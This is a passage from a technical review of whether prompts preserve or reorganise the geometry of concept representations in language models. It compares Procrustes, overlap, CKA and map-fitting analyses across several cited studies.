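Some of the numerical order may also come from the sentences. In "The number after two is three", the target follows its neighbour, as it does in several other examples. If a model mixed a little of the previous number into each vector, the vectors for 3 and 4 would both contain some of the vector for 3, and those for 4 and 5 would both contain some of the vector for 4. The nine vectors would then show some numerical order even if the model had no general number line. The quantity sentence in the table doesn't have this problem.

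### Parity and primality

The two property tasks fit the view less well. In Qwen2.5-Math, the direction that separates odd from even numbers is almost perpendicular to the direction of increasing magnitude (88.8 degrees). The direction that separates primes from composites is 68.8 degrees from the magnitude direction. Hu and colleagues conclude that the model stores magnitude and parity separately, so it can use one for a task without disturbing the other.

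Adding a perpendicular direction can change which numbers are close together even when it leaves the original number line intact. If the numbers sit one unit apart on a line, 3 is nearer to 4 than to 5. If a prompt then moves the even numbers two units sideways, the distance from 3 to 4 becomes $\sqrt{1^2 + 2^2} \approx 2.24$, while the distance from 3 to 5 is still 2. This is a reorganisation by the definition used here, because 3 is now nearer to 5 than to 4.

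Hu and colleagues found that linear maps matched the parity and primality tasks to the others less well, and they suggest that these two tasks may add non-linear structure. Another possible explanation is the wording of the prompts. The example sentence for 3 contains the word "odd" before the number, and the one for 4 would presumably contain "even", so some of the separation between odd and even numbers could come from those words. Hu and colleagues also don't specify whether their average disparity of 0.010 includes parity and primality, so it is unclear how much these exceptions affect the main result.

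### How the same shape can occupy different directions

To test whether tasks use separate directions, Hu and colleagues measured subspace overlap. A subspace here is the set of directions along which the items vary under one prompt. The calculation finds the $k$ perpendicular directions $v_1, \dots, v_k$ that capture the most variance under prompt A, then works out how much of the variance under prompt B lies along them:

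$$\text{overlap} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k} \lVert X_B v_i \rVert^2}{\lVert X_B \rVert^2}$$

An overlap of 0 means the items vary along entirely different directions under the two prompts. In Qwen2.5-Math, most pairs of tasks scored below 0.2. The closely related successor and predecessor tasks scored 0.36 to 0.42.

Low overlap may seem to contradict low disparity, but overlap depends on which directions the items vary along, and disparity doesn't.

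The earlier example of four concepts at (±2, ±1) shows how the two measures can give different results. Suppose the model has two more dimensions, and a new prompt moves the joyful career story from (2, 1, 0, 0) to (0, 0, 2, 1) and the other three concepts in the same way.

| Change under the new prompt | Overlap ($k = 2$) | Disparity |
|---|---|---|
| All four concepts move to the other two dimensions | 0 | 0 |
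| The two travel concepts trade places | 1 | 0.36 |

In the first row, every concept leaves its original plane, but a rotation maps the old rectangle exactly onto the new one. The summed squared movement is 40, all from the rotation part of the split described above. In the second row, the concepts stay in the same plane, but their relations change.

Brain recordings contain similar cases. *Reorganization between preparatory and movement population responses in motor cortex* (Elsayed, Lara and colleagues, 2016) reports recordings from 127 neurons in one monkey and 98 in another, made while the animals prepared to reach for a target and then reached. The ten main directions of activity during preparation captured very little of the variance during movement. Yet a linear function of the preparatory activity predicted the movement activity with an $R^2$ of 0.95 in one monkey and 0.97 in the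 other. The researchers call this arrangement "orthogonal but linked".

A linear formula can stretch some directions more than others, so this result does not show that distances stayed the same. *Stable and Dynamic Coding for Working Memory in Primate Prefrontal Cortex* gives more direct evidence. Monkeys remembered one of eight locations. Their pattern of neural activity changed between when they saw the cue and when they held it in memory, but the distance matrices from the two periods correlated at 0.91.

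*Inferential planning in the frontal cortex* describes a clear example. Monkeys memorised a sequence of three targets chosen from six arranged in a hexagon. Activity in prefrontal cortex contained a hexagon for each place in the sequence, and the three hexagons lay in nearly perpendicular planes. The brain could therefore use the same layout for each place without confusing the first target with the second.

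These cases make it plausible that a network would use rotation to keep tasks apart. Evidence that a language model does so must include a comparison with chance, because two small random sets of directions in a large space are usually almost perpendicular. Elsayed and colleagues drew random sets of directions from the space occupied by the activity of the neurons they recorded, and found that the real sets overlapped even less than the random ones. Hu and colleagues report no such baseline for language models.

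A rough calculation suggests that their overlaps are not especially low. Five sentences for each of nine numbers give 45 vectors per task, which vary along at most 44 directions. Qwen2.5-7B has 3,584 dimensions, so 44 random directions would capture about 1.2% of the variance. An overlap of 0.1 is about eight times that, so although it is low compared with full reuse of the same directions, it isn't evidence that the model pushes tasks apart. The score also depends on $k$, which Hu and colleagues set to the average number of directions needed to cover 95% of the variance.

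They also ran canonical correlation analysis on each pair of tasks, after discarding the smaller directions. Most pairs scored between 0.80 and 0.90. They take this as evidence that tasks in different subspaces share a relational structure.

The canonical correlations of 0.80 to 0.90 are a weaker result than the low Procrustes disparity, because canonical correlations ignore unequal stretching. They are also high by chance when there are many directions and few items. With 20 directions and 45 unrelated vectors per task, the average squared correlation would be $20/44 \approx 0.45$, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.67. The observed scores do suggest that one task's vectors can be largely predicted from another's, but the evidence for unchanged distances comes from the Procrustes analysis.

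### A thousand words in 23 models

Stable relations are unusually easy to find among nine ordered numbers. In July 2026, Hu and colleagues extended the work to about 1,000 words. Their study of shared geometry covers 23 models from six families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Besides the neutral template, they used five that draw attention to the word's category, sensory properties, typical situation, emotional associations or place in general knowledge.

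Words typically move at an angle of 38 to 50 degrees to the average direction, so the shared direction accounts for only about 40% to 60% of the squared length of a typical movement. This is not a pure shift, which would move every word by the same amount in the same direction.

The part of the movement specific to each word doesn't follow one main direction either. Hu and colleagues scaled all the movements to the same length and found that the leading direction of variation held only 7% to 15% of the variance. The calculation subtracts the average movement first, so the low percentage doesn't mean that the shared shift is small.

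Some of the variation between words is related to their meanings. Words with many close neighbours in an older set of word vectors moved less, with correlations of −0.22 to −0.32 across four models and three depths. Concrete words such as "carpet" strayed less from the average direction than abstract words such as "belief", with correlations of −0.21 to −0.41. These correlations are consistent but modest. Squaring them suggests that neighbourhood density accounts for about 5% to 10% of the variation in rank, and concreteness for 4% to 17%.

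Words move by different amounts, which counts against a pure shift, but a rotation or a uniform expansion could also move them unevenly without changing their relations. Points near the centre of an expansion move least, so if words with many close neighbours sat near the middle of the set, an expansion could also produce the link between movement and density. The correlations cannot distinguish this from a real change in structure, because they relate each word's movement to a property of the word, not to its starting position.

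Hu and colleagues conclude that concepts are stable because their relations remain consistent, and flexible because context moves each one differently. Their main evidence for stability is agreement between models. For about 300 words in the same template, CKA was above 0.7 at matching depths for most pairs of models. The words' movements also agreed between models. The researchers predicted how a held-out word would move in one model by combining the movements of other words in that model, giving the most weight to words that moved like the held-out word in a second model. These predictions had some success even after the researchers subtracted the average movement, while predictions with shuffled weights had almost none.

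Agreement between models doesn't show that either model keeps its structure when the prompt changes. Suppose two models both group stories by topic under one question and by emotion under another. Their distance matrices could match perfectly under each question, even though both models reorganised the stories between questions. The stories would also move in matching ways in both models. The study therefore supports the claim that different models respond to context in similar ways, which could be true whether or not each model preserves the relations between stories.

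A direct test would compare, within a single model, the distances between the 1,000 words under the neutral template with those under each of the other templates. The study collected the vectors needed for this comparison but does not report it.

### Stability within one model

Xu and colleagues compared distance matrices within one model, Llama 3 70B. They changed the number and selection of worked examples in its prompt and tested whether the concepts of 1,854 everyday objects kept their relations to one another.

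The similarity matrix from a prompt with one example had a rank correlation of 0.800 with the matrix from a prompt with 120 examples. With 24 examples, the correlation was 0.970. The prompts used different random selections of examples, so this is good evidence that the model converges on a similar set of relations once the task is clear.

The researchers also measured whether the line from one concept to another keeps its direction when the context changes. They computed the cosine similarity between each pair's difference vectors in the two contexts and averaged it over all pairs of concepts. The average rose from 0.840 with one example to 0.974 with 24. A cosine of 0.974 corresponds to an angle of about 13 degrees, so the concepts kept their relations and also rotated very little.

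This differs from the number study, in which most tasks had little overlap in direction. A likely reason is that Xu and colleagues changed the examples but not the task, which was always to name the thing described. Their evidence for stable relations is stronger than that from the nine numbers because it covers many more concepts, but it comes from a milder change of prompt. It doesn't show that the same objects would keep their relations if one prompt asked about their colour and another about their use.

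Xu and colleagues also report a rank correlation of 0.976 between agreement with the 120-example matrix and the model's accuracy at naming the concept. They take this as a sign that the model uses the structure. But accuracy and agreement both rose with the number of examples, so the two would correlate even if neither caused the other.

Two other studies support parts of the relational view. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) finds that the subspace models use to track which entity has which attribute changes position between contexts. Adding the average difference between two contexts made predictions from one to the other more accurate. *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that models represent the structure of a set of relations separately from the identities of the entities in it. This would help a model apply a familiar structure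 to new entities, but it doesn't show whether the same concepts keep their distances under two prompts.

The relations may also persist only when the prompt doesn't specify different ones. Models normally arrange the days of the week in a circle, but *Context Is King* (2026) finds that when a prompt states a conflicting order for cyclic concepts like these, the new order replaces the circle.

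## The view that prompts reorganise concepts

Cheng and Kriegeskorte argue that changing the question changes which items lie close together. No rotation can produce such a change, so Procrustes alignment should leave a substantial residual.

### Distances that follow the question

Their study, from June 2026, covers six models. OPT-2.7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen3-8B take text, while BLIP-2, LLaVA-OneVision-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B also take images. Each dataset has two attributes that a prompt can ask about.

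| Dataset | Items | Attributes |
|---|---|---|
| EmotionalStory | 1,920 short stories | Topic, emotion |
| WritingStyle | 1,440 short passages | Topic, writing style |
| Number | 1,247 sentences | Numbers mentioned, kind of numerical task |
| EmoSet | 1,600 images | Content, emotion evoked |
| StyleTransfer | 1,920 images | Scene, artistic style |
| COCO | 1,000 photographs | Whether people are present, how many |

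For each question, the researchers built a target distance matrix from the correct labels. When the question is how many people are in a photograph, for example, the target distance between two photographs is the difference between their counts. They then computed the rank correlation between the target matrix and the distance matrix from the model's hidden states.

The match with a question's target grew with depth. In the top layers, it was clearly higher when the model had received that question than when it had received the other. In LLaVA-OneVision, the closer two photographs were in number of people, the more similar their hidden states were after "How many people are in this image?" This gradient did not appear after "Are there people in this image?"

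The difference in rank correlation is the best evidence for the view, and it doesn't depend on fitting any map. Shifting, rotating or uniformly scaling an arrangement preserves the rank order of its distances. If the second question had changed the first arrangement only in these ways, both arrangements would have the same rank correlation with any target. They don't, so the ratios between distances must have changed.

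However, the prompt may change only part of how the model represents the concepts. The hidden states come from the last input token, where the model prepares its answer. Joyful stories may cluster there because the model is about to output "joy" for all of them. This still reorganises the vectors, but the representations at the stories' own words could stay largely the same.

### Five maps from one prompt to another

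To find out what kind of change a prompt makes, Cheng and Kriegeskorte fitted five maps from the hidden states under prompt A to those under prompt B. Each map applies one rule to all items and includes the maps above it in the table as special cases.

| Map | Formula | Can it change the rank order of distances? |
|---|---|---|
| Shift | $x + b$ | No |
| Rotation with one scale | $b + c(x-a)Q$ | No |
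| Rotation with a scale per axis | $b + (x-a)QD$ | Yes |
| Affine | $b + (x-a)M$ | Yes |
| Nonlinear | $b + g(x-a)$ | Yes |

Here $a$ and $b$ are vectors, $c$ is a positive number, and $Q$ is orthogonal. Rotation with one scale is therefore ordinary Procrustes alignment. The diagonal matrix $D$ stretches each axis separately. $M$ can be any matrix, so it can also mix the axes. The nonlinear function $g$ is a small neural network with 512 hidden units, and a larger one might explain more.

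The researchers used five-fold cross-validation, fitting each map on four-fifths of the stories and testing it on the remaining fifth, until every story had been tested. Testing on held-out stories matters most for the affine map, which has about 16.8 million adjustable parameters in 4,096 dimensions and could otherwise fit the stories perfectly without capturing a pattern that generalises.

The score for map $k$ is the share of the total movement that it explains on the test items:

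$$R_k^2 = 1 - \frac{\lVert X^B - f_k(X^A) \rVert^2}{\lVert X^B - X^A \rVert^2}, \qquad \Delta R_k^2 = R_k^2 - R_{k-1}^2$$

The incremental $R^2$, written $\Delta R_k^2$, is a map's $R^2$ minus that of the map before it. For the shift, which is the first map, it equals $R^2$. The five increments and the share that the nonlinear map leaves unexplained add up to 1. An increment can be negative because a more flexible map can do worse on new items.

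The researchers fitted the maps to six groups of prompt pairs:

| Kind of pair | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| Two attributes, open questions | What topic is this text about? | What emotion does this text express? |
| Two attributes, yes/no questions | Is this about a career? | Does this text express joy? |
| One attribute, open to yes/no | What emotion does this text express? | Does this text express joy? |
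| One attribute, yes/no questions | Does this text express joy? | Does this text express sadness? |
| Irrelevant to open | What is the capital of France? | What emotion does this text express? |
| Irrelevant to yes/no | What is the capital of France? | Does this text express joy? |

The shift had the largest increment in all six groups. The affine map came next, followed by rotation with one scale, while the scale per axis and the nonlinear map added the least. The paper plots these increments without printing their values, so their order is clearer than their sizes. The shift dominated in early layers, and the more flexible maps contributed mainly from the middle of the network onwards, peaking in the final layers.

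The kind of change depends partly on the model, even when the prompts are the same. In early layers, the shift explained less of the change in OPT-2.7B than in Llama 3 and Qwen3, while rotation and scaling explained more. In Llama 3 and Qwen3, rotation mattered most between two yes/no questions about the same attribute, such as one about joy and one about sadness. OPT-2.7B showed the opposite pattern, with the shift explaining more for those pairs.

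Maps fitted on one dataset kept much of their explanatory power on another, but not equally in both directions. In Llama 3, maps fitted on WritingStyle worked fairly well on EmotionalStory. When the shift was fitted on EmotionalStory and applied to WritingStyle, it explained much less in deeper layers. So even the "common" shift is partly specific to the texts used to fit it.

Cheng and Kriegeskorte also report an alignment dimensionality, the number of singular values of $X_A^\top X_B$ that exceed 1% of the largest one. Among the text models, this number was higher for EmotionalStory than for the other two datasets, and Llama 3 tended to have lower values than OPT-2.7B and Qwen3. A stricter threshold of 10% gave the same pattern.

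Alignment dimensionality counts the directions along which the items vary together under both prompts. A high value does not by itself show that the alignment rotates the items far or in a complicated way, because two identical tables can have a high value and need no rotation.

### How a small share can hide a large reorganisation

The shift explains most of the movement, even though it can't change any distance and the distances clearly changed. This is possible because $R^2$ is measured relative to the total movement, which a large shift makes very large.

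Suppose the emotion prompt halves the topic coordinates of the four concepts used earlier, doubles their mood coordinates and shifts all four points by (10, 0).

| Concept | Topic prompt | Emotion prompt | Squared movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joyful career | (2, 1) | (11, 2) | 82 |
| Sad career | (2, −1) | (11, −2) | 82 |
| Joyful travel | (−2, 1) | (9, 2) | 122 |
| Sad travel | (−2, −1) | (9, −2) | 122 |

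The joyful career story was 2 from the sad career story and 4 from the joyful travel story. These distances are now 4 and 2, so its nearest neighbour is now the story with the same mood instead of the one with the same topic. The total squared movement is 408, and the shift accounts for 400 (98.0%). Rotation with a single scale for all axes explains only another 0.2%. A separate scale for each axis explains the remaining 1.8%, which contains the entire reorganisation.

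The Procrustes disparity in this example is 0.36, which is far from negligible. When a researcher fits and tests on the same items, the share left unexplained after rotation with one scale is related to the disparity by

$$1 - R^2 = \frac{\lVert X_B \rVert^2}{\lVert X^B - X^A \rVert^2}\, M^2$$

In the example, this is $(20/408) \times 0.36 = 0.018$. A larger shift would reduce the left-hand side further without changing $M^2$. An incremental $R^2$ therefore can't be read as a Procrustes disparity, and it can be small even when the shape changes a lot.

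Cheng and Kriegeskorte interpret the affine map's advantage as a sign that prompts mix different dimensions of the hidden state. A simpler change, in which a prompt only strengthens one direction and weakens another, could also produce this advantage, because the scale-per-axis map can stretch only along the hidden state's own coordinate axes. If the topic and mood directions in the example lay at 45° to those axes, the scale-per-axis map would explain nothing extra, and the affine map would account for the whole 1.8%.

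Cross-validation may also favour the affine map over rotation. Each fit uses 1,536 of the 1,920 stories. Once centred, these span at most 1,535 of the 4,096 dimensions in Llama 3 8B, so a new story's vector will normally have a part outside their span. The affine map, fitted by ridge regression (a method that penalises large weights), sends this part to zero. An orthogonal matrix preserves length, so it turns the same part in an arbitrary direction and adds to the error. Some of the affine map's gain could come from avoiding this error rather than from a change of shape.

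The comparison of distance matrices still shows that the structure changed, because neither problem affects it. The two problems only make it less certain how much of that change the affine map's increment measures.

### Replacing one hidden state

A map can fit the hidden states well without capturing anything the model uses. To test this, Cheng and Kriegeskorte ran a model on a new item under prompt A, replaced the last token's hidden state at one layer with its mapped version, and let the model continue. For comparison, they also substituted the real hidden state from prompt B. This gives an upper limit for what a replacement at one position can achieve, because the rest of the context still comes from prompt A.

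In this part of the study, prompt B was an open question. A keyword search scored each answer for relevance (whether it addressed the attribute in prompt B at all) and accuracy (whether it gave the correct label).

The shift and the rotation with one scale left the geometric match with prompt B's target unchanged, as they must. Scaling each axis separately improved the match, and the affine map was the first to come close to the structure under prompt B. The nonlinear map matched best, but its improvement over the affine map was smaller than the affine map's improvement over separate scaling.

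The shift alone moved the answers a long way towards those for prompt B, and rotation with one scale moved them closer still, although neither changes the ratios between distances. Each of the remaining maps improved the answers further.

The paper includes some answers from the two newer image models. The models were asked whether a photograph contained people, then given hidden states mapped towards the question of how many people it contained. The table below shows how many photographs got the same answer from each map as from the real hidden state from prompt B, counting "0" and "zero" as the same answer.

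| Map | LLaVA-OneVision, layer 22 | Qwen3-VL, layer 27 |
|---|---|---|
| Shift | 4 of 7 | 0 of 5 |
| Rotation with one scale | 6 of 7 | 2 of 5 |
| Rotation with a scale per axis | 6 of 7 | 3 of 5 |
| Affine | 7 of 7 | 5 of 5 |
| Nonlinear | 7 of 7 | 5 of 5 |

These examples are illustrations, not success rates, but they help explain what the shift does. In LLaVA-OneVision, it changed "yes" to "two", "five", "four" or "one", depending on the photograph. The shift seems to make the model answer with a number, but it is the same for every photograph, so it can't contain the number of people in any of them. That number must come from the rest of the hidden state or from the later layers, which can still attend to the image.

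The shift worked less well when prompt A had nothing to do with the image. When prompt A was "What is 2+2?", the shift produced "two" for six of the seven photographs and "4" for the other. Rotation with one scale factor did much better in the comparable test that started from "What is the capital of France?", matching the reference answer for five of the seven photographs, as many as the affine map.

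Rotation alone often succeeded in these examples, which counts against the view that reorganisation drives behaviour. A rotation preserves the structure completely, but it can move information about the number of people into the directions that later layers use to produce an answer.

Cheng and Kriegeskorte acknowledge several limits. All their prompts are zero-shot instructions, which contain no worked examples, and the study doesn't cover trained prompts or long contexts. The intervention also changes only one layer and one token, whereas a real prompt can affect every token that follows it. *Steer Like the LLM*, a paper on controlling models by editing their hidden states, suggests why this could matter. It observes that such edits often work less well than prompts, and tries to close the gap by estimating a separate intervention strength for each token position.

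### Instructions, examples and trained prompts

Kirsanov and colleagues studied the kinds of prompt that Cheng and Kriegeskorte left out, and also examined the sentence's own tokens. They used 1,000 synthetic sentences, each with a sentiment, a topic and an intent (such as sarcastic or literal). Each attribute had five categories. Their main model was the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, and they repeated the work with Gemma-2-2B and two public datasets.

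The researchers compared three kinds of prompt. An instruction listed the possible categories. A prompt with demonstrations contained 1 to 40 labelled sentences. A soft prompt consisted of 1 to 20 vectors placed before the input sentence. The researchers trained these vectors while keeping the model's own weights fixed.

Their main measure, manifold capacity, describes how easily a linear classifier can separate the categories. The calculation projects the hidden states into a random space with fewer dimensions and finds the critical number, $D^*$, at which separating one category from the rest goes from unlikely to likely. For $P$ categories, the capacity is

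$$\alpha = \frac{P}{D^*}$$

Five categories that need 10 dimensions have a capacity of 0.5. If they need only 5, the capacity is 1.

| Prompt | Average over the sentence's tokens | Last token | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Little change | Higher capacity from about layer 8 | Better than up to five demonstrations |
| Demonstrations | Higher capacity in early to middle layers | Higher capacity than with an instruction | Better than an instruction with more than five |
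| Soft prompt | Change only in later layers | Capacity between the other two, rising later | Better than demonstrations |

Prompts that lead to similar accuracy can therefore change the hidden states in different places. The results also bear on the objection that reorganisation at the last token only prepares the model to answer. The objection is plausible for instructions, because they hardly affected the sentence averages. But demonstrations did change those averages, well before the model had to produce a label.

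The change in the sentence averages was nearly the same whether the demonstrations used correct labels, arbitrary letters or consistently swapped labels, such as "Anger" for joyful sentences. Seeing similar sentences seems to have mattered more than learning which label went with which sentences. At the last token, letters gave a much lower capacity than words. Swapped labels gave about the same capacity as correct ones, although the model's accuracy was low.

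Kirsanov and colleagues also measured one attribute while prompting for another. In the final layers, more demonstrations of an unrelated task made the categories harder to separate, and soft prompts did so even more strongly. The reorganisation view predicts this result. On that view, a model better prepared to report topic loses some of the separation between moods.

Capacity alone can't establish a reorganisation, because the linear classifier's boundary has to pass through the origin. A common shift could move the categories relative to the origin and change their capacity while leaving every distance alone. The researchers' measure of dimension gives firmer evidence. They computed the participation ratio of each category from the variances $\lambda_i$ along its main directions:

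$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

The ratio is 2 when two directions have equal variance and 1.28 when their variances are 7 and 1. Shifts, rotations and uniform scaling can't change it. The ratio fell in the sentence averages under demonstrations, and in the last-token vectors under both instructions and demonstrations, so the shape of the categories did change.

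### Structure that comes from the context

The contexts studied so far concern properties that the items already had. A stronger test is to give familiar words new relations. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, placed unrelated words such as "apple" and "bird" at random on a grid and gave Llama-3.1-8B long sequences in which each word was a grid neighbour of the one before. As the sequence grew, the words' average vectors came to be arranged like the grid.

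The days of the week were harder to reorganise. When Park and colleagues arranged them in a new circle, the usual order still occupied the two directions with the most variance, and the new order was added in the third and fourth. With enough context, the model nevertheless predicted the next day according to the new order. Here too, a structure with a modest share of the variance accompanied a large change in behaviour.

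*Context Is King* reports a more complete change when a prompt explicitly states a new order for the weekdays. In Gemma 4 31B, the distance matrix for weekdays at the last token had an average correlation of 0.87 with the stated order and −0.03 with the usual one. The new order also appeared when the prompt just mentioned a day or asked for a short story, so it was not only preparation for a question about order. When the prompt arranged the same days in a hierarchy, their distances followed their level in the hierarchy. But Qwen-3.5 9B kept the usual circle, and Llama-3.1-8B did not form the new order at all.

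A change can also affect only some of the items. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports that statements a model represents as factual at the start of a conversation can later be represented as non-factual, and vice versa. The switch mainly affected information relevant to the conversation, while general knowledge stayed largely in place. The two groups must therefore have moved relative to each other, at least along the direction that separates fact from non-fact. If every statement had switched, the change could have been a reflection, which preserves all distances.

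Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*, studied a different kind of structure, the path that hidden states trace from one token to the next. If $v_k$ is the step from token $k$ to token $k+1$, the curvature at that point is the angle between two successive steps:

$$c_k = \arccos\left(\frac{v_{k+1} \cdot v_k}{\lVert v_{k+1} \rVert \, \lVert v_k \rVert}\right)$$

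An angle of 0 means the path continues in a straight line. The researchers measured straightening as the fall in average curvature between the first layer and a later one. Shifting, rotating or uniformly scaling the representations does not change these angles, so a systematic difference in straightening between contexts means a difference in shape.

They tested the base version of Gemma-2-27B on a grid task like the one above, with 36 words and up to 1,024 tokens of context. In the middle layers, five-word test sequences followed straighter paths after a long context than after a short one, by 0.75 standard deviations. The paths also used fewer dimensions, by 1.37 standard deviations. In a harder version, the words belonged to hidden groups and the grid connected the groups. The paths became straighter there too, by 1.16 standard deviations, and by 0.6 even for pairs of words that had never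 appeared next to each other in the context.

Prompts with worked examples gave a different result. When the task was to name a country's capital, the path through the fixed text between question and answer became steadily straighter as the number of examples grew. The path through the answer itself didn't change significantly ($p = 0.72$), even though the analysis included only correct answers. When the task was to answer riddles, the answer's path was one standard deviation less straight after eight examples.

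Hosseini and colleagues conclude that models use different mechanisms for different kinds of context. Worked examples may change the structure even without straightening, because curvature compares neighbouring tokens, and categories of sentences can regroup without affecting it. In the grid task, straightening correlated at 0.99 with the scores the model gave to valid next words. But this figure comes from only five context lengths, and both quantities rose with context, so it is weak evidence that one caused the other. The researchers did not intervene on the paths, and they tested only one family of models.

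### Small changes with large effects

Cheng and Kriegeskorte conclude that the parts of the change beyond the shift affect behaviour more than their share of the variance would suggest. This is probably correct, but it isn't a good reason to call the change a reorganisation. The variance adds up movement in thousands of dimensions, while the model's answer depends much more on some directions than on others. A small movement in a sensitive direction can change the answer whether it is part of a shift, a rotation or a change of shape.

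In their own intervention, both shape-preserving maps altered the answers, so behaviour can change without any reorganisation. The case for saying that prompts "reorganise" concepts therefore has to come from the distances. That evidence is good because the distance matrices moved towards the target of the new question in a way that no shift, rotation or uniform scaling could produce.

It is less certain that the reorganisation itself affects behaviour. The affine map's better answers suggest that it does, but the map may also have been better at carrying new items into the right directions, for the reasons given above. The design tests a change of shape only in combination with a shift and a rotation. A more decisive test would change the distances between items while keeping their average position and main directions fixed, then check whether the answers changed.

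The conflict with the number study may also be smaller than it seems, because Hu and colleagues took their vectors at the number or word itself, whereas Cheng and Kriegeskorte used the last token of the prompt. *Context Is King* compared both positions in the same sentences after telling Gemma that the days had a new order. The distances still followed the usual order at the word for the day, but followed the new one by the end of the sentence.

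## The view that geometry alone does not show what a model computes

Sceptics argue that the distances between hidden states do not determine what a model does with them. A model can give different answers from two sets of vectors with the same shape, and it can give the same answer when the shapes differ. If so, a Procrustes disparity measures a change in the vectors, but researchers need further evidence to show that the computation changed.

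A very small model illustrates both cases. Suppose a later layer uses only the first coordinate of each vector. The four concepts used earlier are at (±2, ±1), with topic on the first axis and mood on the second. Each also has a third coordinate, which starts at 0.

| Change under the new prompt | Disparity | What the later layer reads |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2 for career, −2 for travel |
| Quarter turn of the first two axes | 0 | −1 for joyful, 1 for sad |
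| Third coordinate becomes 3 for joyful career and sad travel, −3 for the others | 0.64 | 2 for career, −2 for travel |

The quarter turn preserves every distance, but the layer now reads mood instead of topic. In the last row, the joyful career story's nearest neighbour is now the sad travel story, which shares neither its topic nor its mood, but the layer reads exactly what it read before.

### One function, many geometries

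Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, study how freely a two-layer linear network can arrange its hidden vectors. The network turns an input $x$ into a hidden vector $W_1x$ and then into an output $W_2W_1x$. For any invertible matrix $T$, replacing $W_1$ with $TW_1$ and $W_2$ with $W_2T^{-1}$ gives the same output, because $T^{-1}T$ cancels. But the ratios of the distances between the hidden vectors change unless $T$ only rotates, reflects or uniformly scales them.

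This freedom is nearly unlimited. Braun and colleagues demonstrated it with a network that had to link items to their positions in a hierarchy. They chose weights that solved the task perfectly while arranging the items' hidden vectors in the shape of an elephant.

Braun and colleagues also prove that some networks lack this freedom. Among all the weights that solve a task, those with the smallest total squared size give a table of inner products that depends only on the training data. Noise in the weights favours such solutions. For example, a network with one number per layer can output its input unchanged using weights of 10 and 0.1, or weights of 1 and 1, but a small error in the second weight affects the output ten times as much in the first case. They find that networks robust to noise in their weights must use a geometry that reflects the task, whereas robustness to noisy inputs and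 good generalisation do not require this.

Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues found a similar separation in nonlinear networks in *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019). They trained 2,880 recurrent networks on each of three tasks. A recurrent network keeps a state vector and updates it at every time step. In one task, the network received occasional pulses of +1 or −1 on three channels and had to report the latest pulse on each.

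Canonical correlation analysis of the networks' geometry, done after discarding the smallest directions of variation, grouped them by architecture and the nonlinear function they used, although all of them did the task well. In some comparisons, a trained network resembled an untrained one of the same type more than a trained one of another type. CKA gave similar groupings.

The researchers then looked for fixed points, states that the update leaves unchanged or nearly unchanged. A typical network had eight stable fixed points, one for each combination of three remembered pulses, and unstable ones that routed the state between them. The pattern of routes was very similar across architectures. This comparison excluded the under 10% of networks that had an unusual number of fixed points, so it slightly overstates the agreement.

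Both studies compare networks with different weights, which limits what they imply about prompts. A new prompt leaves the weights fixed, so a change in the hidden vectors will affect later computation unless it lies in directions that the later layers ignore or compensate for. This leaves much less room for concepts to be rearranged without consequences between prompts than between separately trained networks. But fixed weights also make it more likely that the computation changes while the geometry stays the same. A simple rotation preserves the geometry, but a later layer that doesn't adapt to it may compute something different, as in the quarter turn above.

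### Equal roles, unequal variance

A feature can matter a lot to a model's output but have little effect on the distances between the model's hidden vectors. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small networks to compute two features of a list of 32 binary inputs. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The networks learned both perfectly, and their last layer read both from the same hidden vectors.

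*Representation biases*, a follow-up by Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), reports that the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance in those vectors and the hard feature only about 5%. The hard feature was still no less important to the output. Moving the vectors along its direction flipped the hard answer for every test item without affecting the easy one, and the movement needed was smaller than for the easy feature.

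Suppose a prompt removes one feature from the vectors, and this feature is uncorrelated with the others and lies in directions perpendicular to theirs. The Procrustes disparity then equals the feature's share of the original variance. Losing the easy feature would give a disparity of 0.5 and losing the hard one 0.05, though either loss would ruin exactly one of the two outputs.

Learning order explains part of the imbalance. When Lampinen and colleagues trained the networks on the hard feature first, the gap narrowed, but the easy feature still dominated. The imbalance also arises because the hard feature can be computed in several ways, which spreads its variance over more directions. In transformers, features that came earlier in the output tended to take up more variance. The bias doesn't always favour easy features. One type of image network represented shape more strongly than colour,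 even though it learned colour faster.

These imbalances can make comparisons between networks misleading. The distance matrices of two networks trained on the same kind of hard feature could be less similar to each other than to that of a network that computed only easy features. Using cosine distance instead of Euclidean distance made little difference.

The 2025 follow-up adds an extreme example, homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. The calculation is correct, but every intermediate result is encrypted, so the distances between results need not reveal anything about it. Lampinen and colleagues point out that the method is too slow for many practical uses, and that similar limits may lead real networks to use simpler formats.

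The easy features that researchers find by studying representations do drive behaviour, and people who hold this view do not reject such study. They worry that researchers will miss other features. Experiments that alter hidden states only partly solve this problem, because researchers often use methods that favour high-variance features to choose what to alter.

### Testing the scores against function

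These examples prove that geometry and function can fail to correspond, but not that this usually happens. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, measured how well similarity scores track function in trained networks. They argue that a good score should be sensitive to changes that affect what a network can do, and specific, meaning that other changes don't affect it.

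They compared the unit-size Procrustes residual with CKA and projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA), a form of canonical correlation analysis that weights directions by how much of the representation they account for.

The specificity test used pairs of BERT models that differed only in their random starting point. Such models behave alike, so corresponding layers should get a small distance. PWCCA failed the test because it placed layer 7 of one model further from layer 7 of the other than from any other layer of its own model. CKA did better, placing layer 7 of one model closer to layer 7 of the other than to layers 4 or 10 of its own model. Procrustes was in between, placing corresponding layers closer together than layers of the same model only when the latter were four or five layers apart.

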